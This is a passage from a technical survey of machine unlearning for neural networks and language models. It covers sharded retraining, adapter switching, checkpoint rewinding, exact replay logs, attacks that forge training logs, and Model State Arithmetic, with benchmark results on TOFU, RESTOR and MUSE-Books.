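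The speed-up also depends on the order of the slices. In the four-slice example, it is usually 2.5 if the data most likely to be deleted is in the last slice. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses slices to delete whole classes. Ordinary SISA spreads a class over every slice, so removing the class means repeating all the training. If the class has its own slice, training can restart from the checkpoint saved before that slice. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023), in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, do something similar for models that answer database queries. They sort each table by the column that the deletion refers to, such as age, so that the rows to delete for ages 30 to 35 are next to each other.

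### Switching off adapters instead of retraining

Retraining even one shard can interrupt a service. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) proposes S3T, which avoids most of this retraining for fine-tuned language models. S3T uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, called adapters, in the model's layers.

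S3T trains the adapters in the last layer on slice 1 and then freezes them. It then trains those in the next layer down on slices 1 and 2, freezes them too, and so on. Each adapter therefore depends only on the slices used up to its stage. If someone deletes an example from slice 3, the trainer sets the adapters from stage 3 onwards to zero. This restores the model as it was after stage 2, without retraining or a separate checkpoint for each stage.

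The restored model has no trace of the deleted example, but it has also lost everything it learned from the retained examples in slices 3 and later, so it differs from a model trained on the whole retained set. Deleting an example from slice 1 switches off every adapter.

To limit the loss, the trainer prepares several copies of each shard's model, trained on the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the fourth copy still has three working stages. After another from slice 2, the third copy still has two. A copy becomes useless only when a deletion affects its first slice, so if every slice comes first in one copy, the shard has a working model until deletions have reached all the slices. More copies cannot delay that point, but they can improve the best model available before then. If the trainer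 knows how likely each slice is to be affected, an algorithm chooses varied orders that tend to put the risky slices late.

S3T's layer-by-layer training did little harm to the performance of Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 2 13B scored 51.6 percent with S3T and 51.8 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. One of the larger losses was on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, where Llama 2 7B scored 43.0 with S3T and 46.3 with ordinary fine-tuning.

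Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested deletion on image classifiers. With 5 shards and 4 slices, SISA without retraining had no working model left after about 40 requests, while S3T lasted longer. Over 1,000 deletions on CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long. These figures exclude the time spent training S3T's extra copies in advance. Like transfer learning with SISA, S3T can delete only fine-tuning data.

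### Rewinding to a checkpoint that has seen the data

In full-batch gradient descent, every step uses every example, so only the starting parameters are free of the forget set's influence. For a run of $T$ steps, *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) loads the checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end, trains for $K$ steps on the retained set, and adds random noise to hide the forget set's remaining influence. With $K = T$, this is full retraining and needs no noise. If no checkpoint was saved, the method reconstructs one by solving for the parameters before each step, which requires the original data.

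The original run and a retraining run drift apart over the first $T-K$ steps because only the original run uses the forget set. After the rewind, both use only retained data. The noise has to be large enough to mask the gap that remains at the end, so the method depends on how the last $K$ steps change that gap.

In *Descend or Rewind?*, the same researchers extend the proof to SGD. For a general non-convex loss, if training keeps the parameters within a bounded region, the average gap is at most

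$$\frac{2Gm}{n\beta}\left[(1+\eta\beta)^T - (1+\eta\beta)^K\right]$$

where $m$ of the $n$ examples have to go, $G$ limits the size of the gradient and $\beta$ limits how quickly it can change. For a convex loss, the bound is proportional to $T-K$. For a strongly convex one, it is proportional to $\gamma^K - \gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is below 1.

The table shows how much noise these bounds require, as a share of the noise needed without a rerun. The values are for 1,000 steps, with $1+\eta\beta = 1.01$ in the non-convex case and $\gamma = 0.99$ in the strongly convex case.

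| Share of training repeated | Strongly convex | Convex | Non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 10% | 63% |

For a strongly convex loss, a short rerun is enough, and the number of steps needed stays bounded however long the original training was. For a neural network under these assumptions, repeating half the training reduces the noise by less than 1 percent. The bound describes the worst case and real runs may drift apart less, but a certificate has to use the bound. The SGD version needs even more noise because the bound holds only on average, which adds a factor of $1/\delta$ to the noise formula, or 1,000 when $\delta = 0.001$.

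Mu and Klabjan tested rewinding on a ResNet-18 that classified photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They deleted all the pictures of a few celebrities and measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that the model correctly ranks a random pair of one man and one woman.

| Model | AUC on forgotten photographs | AUC on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.984 |
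| Rewound by 7–10%, with noise | 0.924 | 0.948 |
| Rewound by 74%, with noise | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| Retrained, without noise | 0.946 | 0.984 |

Mu and Klabjan treat a larger drop on the forgotten photographs as better unlearning. Compared with the retrained model, both rewound models dropped too far. Their test scores also fell, so the noise probably caused part of the drop. The experiment also did not test the certificate. Mu and Klabjan used the same fixed amount of noise for each certified method they compared, and trained in batches of 512 although the original theorem assumes full batches.

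*Descend or Rewind?* compares rewinding with fine-tuning the finished model on the retained set, this time without noise. On hospital records, rewinding moved a small network towards the retrained model, while fine-tuning moved it away from both the original and the retrained model. On the celebrity photographs, fine-tuning barely changed the parameters, while rewinding changed them but left their distance from the retrained model about the same.

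## Replaying recorded training exactly, and what that proves

A rerun from a clean checkpoint matches a specified retraining run bit for bit only if the computer repeats every remaining step exactly. If training is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result, the trainer needs only a log of the inputs to each step, because the computer can recalculate the gradients and updates. Abdullah X built such a system for language models and tested whether it still works after the trainer deletes the forgotten text from the training data.

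### What the log records

GPUs often lack the memory to process a whole batch at once. The trainer then splits the batch into microbatches, adds up their gradients and updates the parameters after the last one. Abdullah X's log has a 32-byte record for each microbatch:

| Field | Bytes | Use during replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the example identifiers | 8 | Check that the list of examples is the right one |
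| Random seed | 8 | Repeat the random draws |
| Learning rate | 4 | Set the size of the step |
| Step number | 4 | Assign the microbatch to its update |
| Number of examples | 2 | Check the size of the microbatch |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
| Checksum | 4 | Detect a damaged record |

The tag is too short to contain the identifiers, so a separate file lists them in order. Each identifier points to a text in the training data. The starting parameters and the optimizer state come from the checkpoint.

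Before each microbatch, the system resets the random number generators to the recorded seed. Otherwise a change to one microbatch could alter the random draws in every later one.

### Leaving out the forgotten examples

The replay follows the original order. When it reaches the identifier of a forgotten text, it substitutes a fixed dummy text and multiplies the dummy's loss by zero, so the dummy adds nothing to the gradient but keeps the microbatch at its original size. The system checks the identifier before it looks up any text, so the trainer can delete the forgotten text before the replay starts. The identifier stays in the list, which could be a problem if it contains someone's name. Abdullah X suggests replacing such identifiers with pseudonyms.

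The dummies have no effect only if the trainer sums the losses instead of averaging them. Suppose four examples have gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the last one is removed. Averaging would raise the weight of each retained example from a quarter to a third. Summing reduces the total from 12 to 6 and leaves the other three contributions unchanged. Dummies would still affect the result in a network with batch normalization, because they would change the batch statistics, but language models normally use other kinds of normalization.

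If an update has no retained examples left, the system skips it but keeps its step number, so later updates still use their original learning rates. Running Adam with a zero gradient would have a different effect, because its running average of earlier gradients would still move the parameters, weight decay would shrink them, and the step counter would advance. With 16 examples per update and a random 5 percent deleted, an empty update practically never occurs. The rule matters when the deleted examples are next to each other.

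### Bit-identical results on three models

Abdullah X continued training two published models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 2.8B, on Wikipedia text. It also trained Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors. For all three models, replaying the training without deleting anything reproduced the original run exactly.

The deletion test compared a reference run, which used dummies in the forgotten slots while the full dataset was still in place, with a replay on a copy of the dataset from which Abdullah X had removed the forgotten texts. On Pythia 160M, the two runs matched for all four deletion requests, which ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent of the examples. They also matched on Pythia 2.8B for a random 5 percent of the examples, and on Llama for 400 TOFU examples. In Pythia 2.8B, the largest model, all 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimizer state were identical.

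The match shows that the computation was deterministic and that the replay did not need the deleted texts. The two runs shared most of their code, so a mistake in that code would have affected both and gone unnoticed. This test did not compare the replay with an independently written training program.

As with the scattered deletion on Pythia 2.8B, the replay saved almost no time on Llama. It took 1,715 seconds, compared with 1,723 for the original run.

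The Llama experiment also shows that a bit-exact deletion may change a model's behavior very little. The average probability of the correct answers to the forgotten questions was 0.168 before the deletion and 0.167 after it. There was little to forget, since the model gave the correct answers to the retained questions a probability of only 0.165. A reference model published for the benchmark, trained separately on the retained questions, reached 0.880. Abdullah X therefore draws no conclusion about forgetting from these scores.

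The method works only if logging starts before training. The Pythia runs continued training finished models, so a replay can remove a Wikipedia text from the continued training but nothing from the original pretraining. Every run used a single GPU with fixed software versions and settings. Abdullah X tested deletion requests separately, not in sequence.

### Exact replay on many GPUs and on other hardware

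Large models train on many GPUs, which makes the order of additions harder to control. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes. Each GPU adds up its own part of a sum, so the grouping changes with the number of GPUs. Some operations add numbers in whatever order the processor finishes computing them. The software may also time several versions of an operation at the start and pick the fastest, which can differ between runs.

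Most training software has a deterministic mode that fixes these choices for one machine. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from reproducibility, which they define as identical bits on different hardware. A run can repeat exactly on one GPU and still produce different results on another model of GPU.

*DASH* (2026) describes determinism on a fixed set of machines as increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce the throughput of one major part of training, the gradient computation for a language model's attention layers, by up to 37.9 percent. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end.

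Reproducing a training run exactly on different hardware takes more work. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues had to fix the rounding of each operation as well as the order of every sum. They also made each random number depend only on the seed and its position. Finally, they defined the sequence of training text independently of the cluster, so changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU loads a piece of text but not which training step uses it.

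Rhyner and colleagues get identical results without fixing the order of additions. A computer that keeps three digits can add 1.2, 3.4 and 5.1 in any order and get 9.7, because no intermediate result needs rounding. Sums in 4-bit training often need no rounding either, since the products of 4-bit numbers have few digits and the hardware adds them with 24 binary digits of precision. The researchers found that 99.2 percent of matrix-multiplication results needed no more than 24 digits. Their method, CertiSum, checks during training whether sums fit within this precision, and uses slower exact arithmetic where the check fails or would rarely succeed. It produced identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model. At the larger input sizes, training steps took 12 to 60 percent longer than with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic.

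These systems remove much of the technical reason for the one-GPU limit, but none of the experiments included a deletion. OPEN-1B's data format would complicate a deletion because it joins documents into a continuous stream and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. Removing a document would shift the boundaries of every later window. Replacing it with filler of the same length would keep the boundaries in place. Setting the document's loss to zero while leaving its text in the window would not be enough, because the model might still use that text when predicting the next document.

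### Several models "trained without the data"

Bit-for-bit equality can only be checked against one specific model, but several training programs fit the description "the same training without these examples". In the one-parameter example, suppose the learning rate halves at each step, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. After the step on the 8, $w$ is 4. With the 2 deleted, only the step on the 6 remains, and its learning rate depends on how the program handles the gap. If the 2's slot stays empty, the 6 is still the third step and $w$ ends at $4 + 0.125 \times (6-4) = 4.25$. If the 6 moves up to fill the slot, it gets the second learning rate and $w$ ends at $4 + 0.25 \times (6-4) = 4.5$.

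Abdullah X compared three such programs on Pythia 160M. The first kept the forgotten examples' slots and filled them with dummy examples, the second filtered the forgotten rows out of each microbatch, and the third repacked the retained examples into full microbatches. The table gives the distance between the first model's parameters and those of each of the other two.

| Deleted examples | Share of the run repeated | Distance, filtered | Distance, repacked |
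|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, middle | 80.3% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late | 40.8% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, random | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

These distances depend little on how much data was removed, since deleting 20 examples gave almost the same figures as deleting 1,013. With a summed loss, each gradient also contains the same retained terms whether the deleted examples are filtered out or their slots are kept. The filtered model must therefore have drifted mainly because a smaller microbatch changes the rounding or the random draws, and small differences grow over a long run. By the end of a full rerun, this drift was as large as the effect of rearranging all the batches.

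The main reasons for keeping the slots are practical. Only the forgotten examples' contribution to the recorded run changes, and because every microbatch keeps its shape, the GPU can use the same operations in the same order. This suits a regulated service that has to reconstruct a model and show how it did so. But nobody would design a training run with empty slots, and the result still depends on the number and positions of the forgotten examples, though not on their content.

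Filtering has the same aim and uses less computation because it skips the dummies. It is enough if an auditor accepts small rounding differences. If the auditor wants identical bits, the trainer has to specify how the computer handles each smaller microbatch.

Repacking, which keeps batches full and skips no steps, comes closest to what a developer who never had the data would have done. Abdullah X considers it the appropriate reference for approximating an independently retrained system. It is harder to combine with checkpoints because many learning-rate schedules depend on the total number of steps, and a smaller dataset fills fewer steps. With such a schedule, a developer without the data would have used slightly different learning rates from the beginning, so even a checkpoint saved before the first forgotten example would not match their run.

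The right program depends on what the deletion is for, so no experiment can determine it. Abdullah X requires the trainer to name the program before claiming exactness.

### Why parameters cannot prove deletion

An outsider may also doubt that the operator ran the declared program at all. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the parameters cannot settle this, and that an ordinary training log cannot either. Their argument has five steps:

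1. A model counts as unlearned if training without the forget set could have produced its parameters.
2. To check this, an auditor takes a log of checkpoints and batches, repeats each step from the checkpoint before it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The auditor has to allow a small error, because computers round differently.
3. Two different batches can produce almost the same update.
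4. The operator can therefore replace every batch that contains a forgotten example with a batch that does not, and leave all the checkpoints as they are.
5. The altered log passes the check, so a model that has not changed at all counts as unlearned.

Replacing the batches in this way is called forging, and in the one-parameter example it can even be exact. With batches of two, the gradient depends only on the average of the two data points, so a batch of 8 and 2 produces the same update as a batch of 4 and 6. An operator who has to delete the 8 could claim to have trained on the 4 and the 6.

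For real networks, Thudi and colleagues rely on the fact that averages over large batches vary little. Let $\mu$ be the average update over all possible examples, $\bar g$ the average over a random batch of $b$, and $\sigma^2$ the total variance of a single example's update. Then

$$\Pr\left[\lVert \bar g - \mu \rVert_2 \ge \varepsilon\right] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 10 percent of random batches of 1,000 are farther than 0.1 from $\mu$, and at most 1 percent of batches of 10,000 are. Two independent batches of 10,000 are therefore within 0.2 of each other at least 98 percent of the time. A tolerance ten times stricter requires batches a hundred times as large, so the general theorem lets the operator choose the batch size and collect unlimited new data.

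They also forged steps in practice for a small image classifier trained on MNIST. To replace a batch that contained the unwanted image, they drew many random batches from the other images and kept the one with the most similar update. With batches of 1,000, the resulting parameters were about $10^{-6}$ away from the recorded ones. Even when they drew the replacements from just 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$.

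Researchers had proposed such logs to prove who trained a model. A thief who has only the finished model would have to invent a whole plausible training history, but an operator pretending to unlearn has the true history and needs to change only the entries that mention the deleted data. Forged logs also work in other disputes, and *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses them to let an operator deny a membership inference claim.

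Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. An operator can claim to have run a particular algorithm and let others check the claim, but cannot use the finished parameters as proof. They consider approximate unlearning invalid if its only justification is closeness to a retrained model.

That conclusion depends heavily on the "could" in the first step. Under Bourtoule and colleagues' definition, unlearning has to produce each model with the right probability, so it isn't enough that a model could have been produced without the data. Thudi and colleagues reply that an operator could adjust how the batches are sampled until the probabilities match too. But the batches would then no longer come from the ordinary random shuffle, so a definition that fixes the sampling method in advance excludes this. Verification error can still be useful in research, because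 a scientist who has honestly trained both models can learn something from the distance between them, even though that distance proves nothing to someone who distrusts the operator.

### How close a forgery can come

Later work has mostly challenged the second step, the auditor's tolerance for small errors. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta et al., 2023) gives conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same update. Every checkpoint sampled met these conditions, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable because it accepts near matches. Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grow during training until the final models are clearly different. An auditor checking a forged log misses this growth because each step is checked from a recorded checkpoint.

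Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider it unrealistic to require an exact match when the auditor doesn't have the original hardware. They measured how far the results of honestly repeating a training step differ from the recorded result. The table gives the largest differences for a small MNIST classifier, with training and checking on an RTX 4090 or a Tesla V100.

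| | Checked on the same GPU | Checked on the other GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Normal settings | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
| Deterministic mode | 0 | $10^{-6}$ |

Most forgeries were much worse than this. When the researchers had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit training. When they had to replace only one example, the error depended on the model's loss on that example. An example with a low loss has a small gradient, so another low-loss example can take its place. Early in training, gradients are larger and a good substitute is harder to find. Since an example normally appears in every epoch, the operator has to forge those early steps too.

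Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries cannot fool an informed auditor, but they acknowledge that choosing the tolerance is difficult. An auditor who sets it at $10^{-8}$ would reject an honest log from the other GPU. At $10^{-6}$, forgeries as close as the best ones by Thudi and colleagues could pass. The margin between forging error and honest error was smallest with bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit number format. When one example had to be removed from a batch of 100, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error. Language models usually train in such formats, with large batches and few repetitions of each text, so these tests on small models are least reassuring for language models.

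No one yet knows whether a step can be forged perfectly. Suliman and colleagues prove that it is impossible for a fully connected network when the batch contains a single example. For larger batches, they prove that under certain conditions infinitely many forged batches give exactly the same gradient, and they construct some with errors of around $10^{-7}$. But the pixel values in these forged images may be invalid, and they know of no efficient way to find forgeries made of real images.

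Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reach a similar conclusion by calculating how much of the space of possible examples could serve as substitutes. For linear regression and one-layer networks, this volume shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance. A random example is therefore very unlikely to be a close substitute, and an operator who needs a near-perfect one would have to use unusual data. The paper proposes that auditors look for such data with statistical tests. The volume result is compatible with the original experiment, in which ordinary images met a looser tolerance.

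Arithmetic that gives the same bits on all hardware would remove the dilemma about tolerance. An auditor using a system like CertiSum or OPEN-1B could require zero error without rejecting honest operators. Approximate forgeries would then fail, but an exact one, like the batch of 4 and 6 in the one-parameter example, would still pass.

### What outputs can show

Testing the model's answers cannot replace checking the procedure. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that several output-based tests can indicate successful unlearning even when the model has not changed.

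Outputs are better at showing that an operator did use certain data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an ordinary membership inference attack is still not enough. The accuser would need to know how often the attack gives a false alarm, which means testing it on models trained without the data, and nobody can retrain a large model for that. They recommend inserting special texts, called canaries, into a document before publication. If the owner picks the canary at random from many equally likely candidates, a model is unlikely to score the chosen one clearly above the others by chance. A random string should also be hard to forge, because text that the model cannot predict has a large gradient and few good substitutes.

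### What a log adds and what an operator could still fake

A replay log is useful against forging if the operator cannot change it later. Before training, the operator can hash the log and the dataset, producing a short code that changes if either does, and give the code to an auditor. After a deletion request, the slot-keeping program must use the original batches, with dummies in the forgotten slots. An auditor who repeats the run gets one particular model, and an operator who has kept the old model can't make the result match it by substituting other examples.

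Thudi and colleagues doubt that an unalterable log would suffice, because the operator could write a new one and present it as a fresh training run. That objection applies when the auditor accepts any plausible log without the data, but not when the auditor accepts only the log registered before training.

Abdullah X's system does not go this far. Its hashes detect accidental damage, but an operator who controls a file and its recorded hash can replace both. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes that a dishonest provider can also manipulate the training data, the sequence of updates and the final model.

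Even with a registered log, an operator could still deceive an auditor. The starting checkpoint may already contain the forgotten data. A copy of a deleted text may stay in the dataset under another identifier, so the replay trains on it again. The operator can also show the auditor the new model while still serving the old one, or keep old checkpoints and backups. To rule these out, someone has to inspect where the data came from and the running service, as well as the training computation.

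Auditing a whole run takes a lot of work because it means repeating the computation. Donaghy and colleagues divide the task among many volunteers, who each check individual steps. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging methods. Once the operator has erased a text, nobody can repeat the original steps that used it, so the auditor has to verify those steps beforehand or rely on the recorded hashes.

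## Estimating the data's effect afresh from an old checkpoint

Few trainers keep a log good enough for replay, but most save checkpoints in case a run crashes. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Model State Arithmetic (MSA), an unlearning method for language models that needs only one such checkpoint, saved before the model was trained on the forget set. While rollback would continue training that checkpoint on the retained data, MSA trains it on the forget set to measure how that data changes the parameters, then subtracts the change from the final model.

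### Forget vectors and retain vectors

Let $w_c$ be the checkpoint and $w_f$ the same checkpoint after training on the forget set alone. The forget vector is $v_f = w_f - w_c$, and the unlearned model is

$$w_u = w_T - \alpha\, v_f$$

where the multiplier $\alpha$ sets how much to subtract. If retained data is available, the trainer can also train a copy of the checkpoint on a sample of it, usually as large as the forget set. The resulting change is the retain vector $v_r$, and the trainer adds a multiple of it back:

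$$w_u = w_T - \alpha\, v_f + \beta\, v_r$$

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, shows why the retain vector can help. The model fits a retained example when $a = 1$ and a forgotten example when $0.6a + 0.8b = 1.4$. Gradient descent moves the model to the nearest point that fits its training data.

| Training data | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both examples | 1 | 1 |
| Retained example only | 1 | 0 |
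| Forgotten example only | 0.84 | 1.12 |

Subtracting the whole forget vector from the model trained on both examples gives $a = 0.16$ and $b = -0.12$, which removes most of what the retained example taught. The two examples overlap because both raise $a$, so no value of $\alpha$ alone produces the retrained model. Setting $\alpha = 0.893$ and $\beta = 0.75$ gives exactly $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. A language model has far more overlaps of this kind, but the method still has only two multipliers, so the correction can only be approximate. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, prove the general version for a linear approximation of fine-tuning. They show that the retrained model keeps the part of the total change that the retained data supports, so only the rest should be removed.

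### Adding changes from different points in training

MSA also assumes that the forget set changes an old checkpoint in much the same way as it changed the model during the original run. This can fail, as the one-parameter example shows. To delete the 2, training on it again from the checkpoint just before it, $w = 4$, gives a forget vector of $-1$. Subtracting half of this vector from 4.5 gives 5, the retrained value. From the starting checkpoint, $w = 0$, the forget vector is $+1$, and subtracting any positive multiple of it moves the model away from 5.

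Large pretrained models may do better. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) points out that fine-tuned copies of one model share a long training history and have very many parameters. Both make it more likely, though not certain, that every model on a straight line between two copies also works well, a property called linear mode connectivity.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption directly in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, though for adding skills instead of removing data. They fine-tuned five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting change to the other checkpoints. The table shows how the last checkpoint then scored on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

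| Source of the added change | Accuracy of the last checkpoint |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| A third of the way through main pretraining | 19.6% |
| Two-thirds of the way through | 17.3% |
| End of main pretraining | 70.3% |
| Halfway through the second, shorter stage | 77.1% |
| The last checkpoint itself (ordinary fine-tuning) | 75.5% |

A change from a nearby checkpoint worked as well as fine-tuning the model directly, but changes from distant checkpoints ruined the model. Most forget sets have far fewer than 220,000 examples and produce smaller changes, so MSA may work with a wider gap between the checkpoint and the model.

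### Forgetting invented authors

The TOFU question set covers 200 fictitious authors. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on all of them and then tried to remove 20. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare each of the unlearned model's answers with the true answer, the retrained model's answer and several wrong ones, and pick the closest. The forgetting score is the share of questions about forgotten authors for which GPT-4o did not pick the true answer. The recovery score is the share of those same questions for which it picked the retrained model's answer. The retention score is the share of questions about retained authors for which it picked either the true answer or the retrained model's answer. A manual check of 200 judgments agreed with GPT-4o 96 percent of the time.

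The main alternatives train the final model further. NPO (negative preference optimization) lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten, as gradient ascent does, but makes smaller updates as that probability falls. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set and keeps them stable on retained text.

| Model | Forgetting | Recovery | Retention |
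|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Retrained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

RMU is the best choice for someone who only wants the facts removed. But it often makes the model refuse questions about the forgotten authors. A model that had never seen them would not refuse, so the refusals can reveal who was in the forget set. MSA comes closest to the retrained model's answers, but it leaves some of the targeted knowledge in the model.

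MSA's recovery score of 0.42 is hard to judge. The retrained model scores 0.99 because GPT-4o is comparing that model's answers with themselves. When asked about an author who wasn't in its training data, the retrained model has to make up a genre or a birthplace, and a second retrained model might well make up different ones. Without scoring a second retrained model, we can't tell how far 0.42 is from the best achievable score.

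Rezaei and colleagues chose the multipliers by trying values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 3 and of $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1.5 and keeping the pair that scored best on 15 percent of the evaluation questions. Trying a pair requires no training, only arithmetic and a test. They tuned the rival methods by the same score, so the comparison is fair. But the score gives double weight to recovery, which can't be measured without the retrained model's answers. An operator handling a real deletion request would have no retrained model and would need another way to choose the multipliers.

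Training MSA's two vectors took five epochs on 400 questions each, while retraining takes five epochs on 3,600, so MSA needed about 22 percent as much training. The saving grows as the forget set becomes a smaller share of the data.

### Undoing misinformation

RESTOR trains a model on documents that contain false information about well-known entities, then tests whether unlearning restores the correct knowledge. The table gives accuracy on its 1,051 questions. SatImp, another competing method, lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten, with a different weight for each token.

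| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the misinformation | 64.80% | 49.76% |
| With the misinformation | 44.31% | 37.60% |
| MSA, checkpoint just before | 63.95% | 47.80% |
| MSA, oldest checkpoint tested | 59.40% | 45.67% |
| SatImp | 49.19% | 40.25% |
| NPO | 48.45% | 34.73% |
| RMU | 41.47% | 36.00% |

The competing methods do badly because making false statements less likely does not make the true ones more likely. But MSA's best results overstate how useful it is, because the false documents made up the entire last stage of training. The ideal model is therefore the checkpoint from before that stage, which an operator could just load. Training this checkpoint on the same documents largely repeats the stage, so subtracting the resulting change from the final model roughly recovers the checkpoint.

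The older checkpoints are a better test because loading them would also discard other training. For Llama, the oldest checkpoint was the pretrained model before instruction training, and MSA still recovered 74 percent of the lost accuracy. For OLMo, the oldest was from an eighth of the way through pretraining, and MSA recovered 66 percent.

### Leakage from forgotten books

MUSE-Books tests the removal of long texts. *EvoMU* (2026) describes the benchmark's forget set as the Harry Potter series and its retained set as pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. One of the benchmark's tests is Min-K%, a membership inference attack that examines the tokens to which a model assigns the lowest probability, since a text from the training data should contain fewer very unlikely tokens. The privacy leakage score compares the attack's result with its result on the retrained model. A score of 0 means the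 results match, a negative score means the forgotten text still looks like training data, and a positive score means it looks less like training data than it should. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retained set.

| OLMo-2-7B | Attack AUC | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.00 | -100 | 0.62 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before | 0.37 | 14.67 | 0.65 |
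| RMU | 0.55 | -17.83 | 0.64 |
| GradDiff | 0.50 | -9.47 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 1.00 | -99.93 | 0.62 |
| Retrained | 0.45 | 0 | 0.67 |

NPO left the books as detectable as before. Rezaei and colleagues treat any AUC below the retrained model's as complete success, which hides over-forgetting. An attacker who knows that forgotten texts look unusually strange can identify them that way. MSA was only slightly better than RMU on this model, judged by how close the leakage score is to 0. The advantage was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where MSA scored -1.37 and RMU scored -46.44.

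Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that the books may also have been in the pretraining data. In that case, both the checkpoint and the retrained model had already been trained on them, and the test measures only how well MSA removes the effect of the extra fine-tuning. MSA saved little computation in this test. The forget set contains more text than the retained set, so by the reported numbers of epochs, training the two vectors took more than four-fifths as much computation as retraining.

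### Vectors taken from the final model

In 2022, before MSA, Ilharco and colleagues proposed subtracting a parameter change to remove a behaviour, under the name "task vectors". They measured the change starting from the model they wanted to edit, so they needed no old checkpoint. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this gives a poor estimate, because the final model has already learned the forget set and mixed it with everything else. A model that already answers the questions correctly also has a low loss on them, so training on them again may reveal little about their original effect.

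The table compares the two sources on TOFU, with scores in the order forgetting, recovery and retention. The earlier checkpoint is the one just before training on TOFU for OLMo and the pretrained model before instruction training for Llama.

| Model and share of authors removed | Vector from earlier checkpoint | Vector from final model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, 10% | 0.84 / 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.82 |
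| Llama-3.1-8B, 10% | 0.82 / 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.27 / 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 10% | 0.79 / 0.39 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.25 / 0.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 5% | 0.78 / 0.43 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.33 / 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1% | 0.65 / 0.38 / 0.97 | 0.62 / 0.40 / 0.94 |

When 5 or 10 percent of the authors were to be forgotten, the vector from the earlier checkpoint gave clearly better recovery, while the final model's vector either removed too little or damaged retained knowledge. At 1 percent (two authors), the two vectors performed about equally. On RESTOR, the final model's vector barely changed Llama's accuracy, from 44.31 to 44.50 percent.

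An old checkpoint does not improve every method. Rezaei and colleagues also ran the rival methods on earlier checkpoints of Llama-3.2-1B and transferred the resulting changes to the final model. Running NPO on the pretrained checkpoint reduced retention from 0.92 to 0.53 and raised recovery only from 0.25 to 0.29. These methods lower the probability of answers the model knows, so there is little to lower in a checkpoint that never learned them.

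### Older checkpoints and later training

OLMo-2-7B had trained on about 4 trillion tokens before the benchmark data, and its published checkpoints let Rezaei and colleagues vary the gap.

| Tokens seen by the checkpoint | TOFU forgetting | TOFU recovery | TOFU retention | MUSE-Books privacy leakage |
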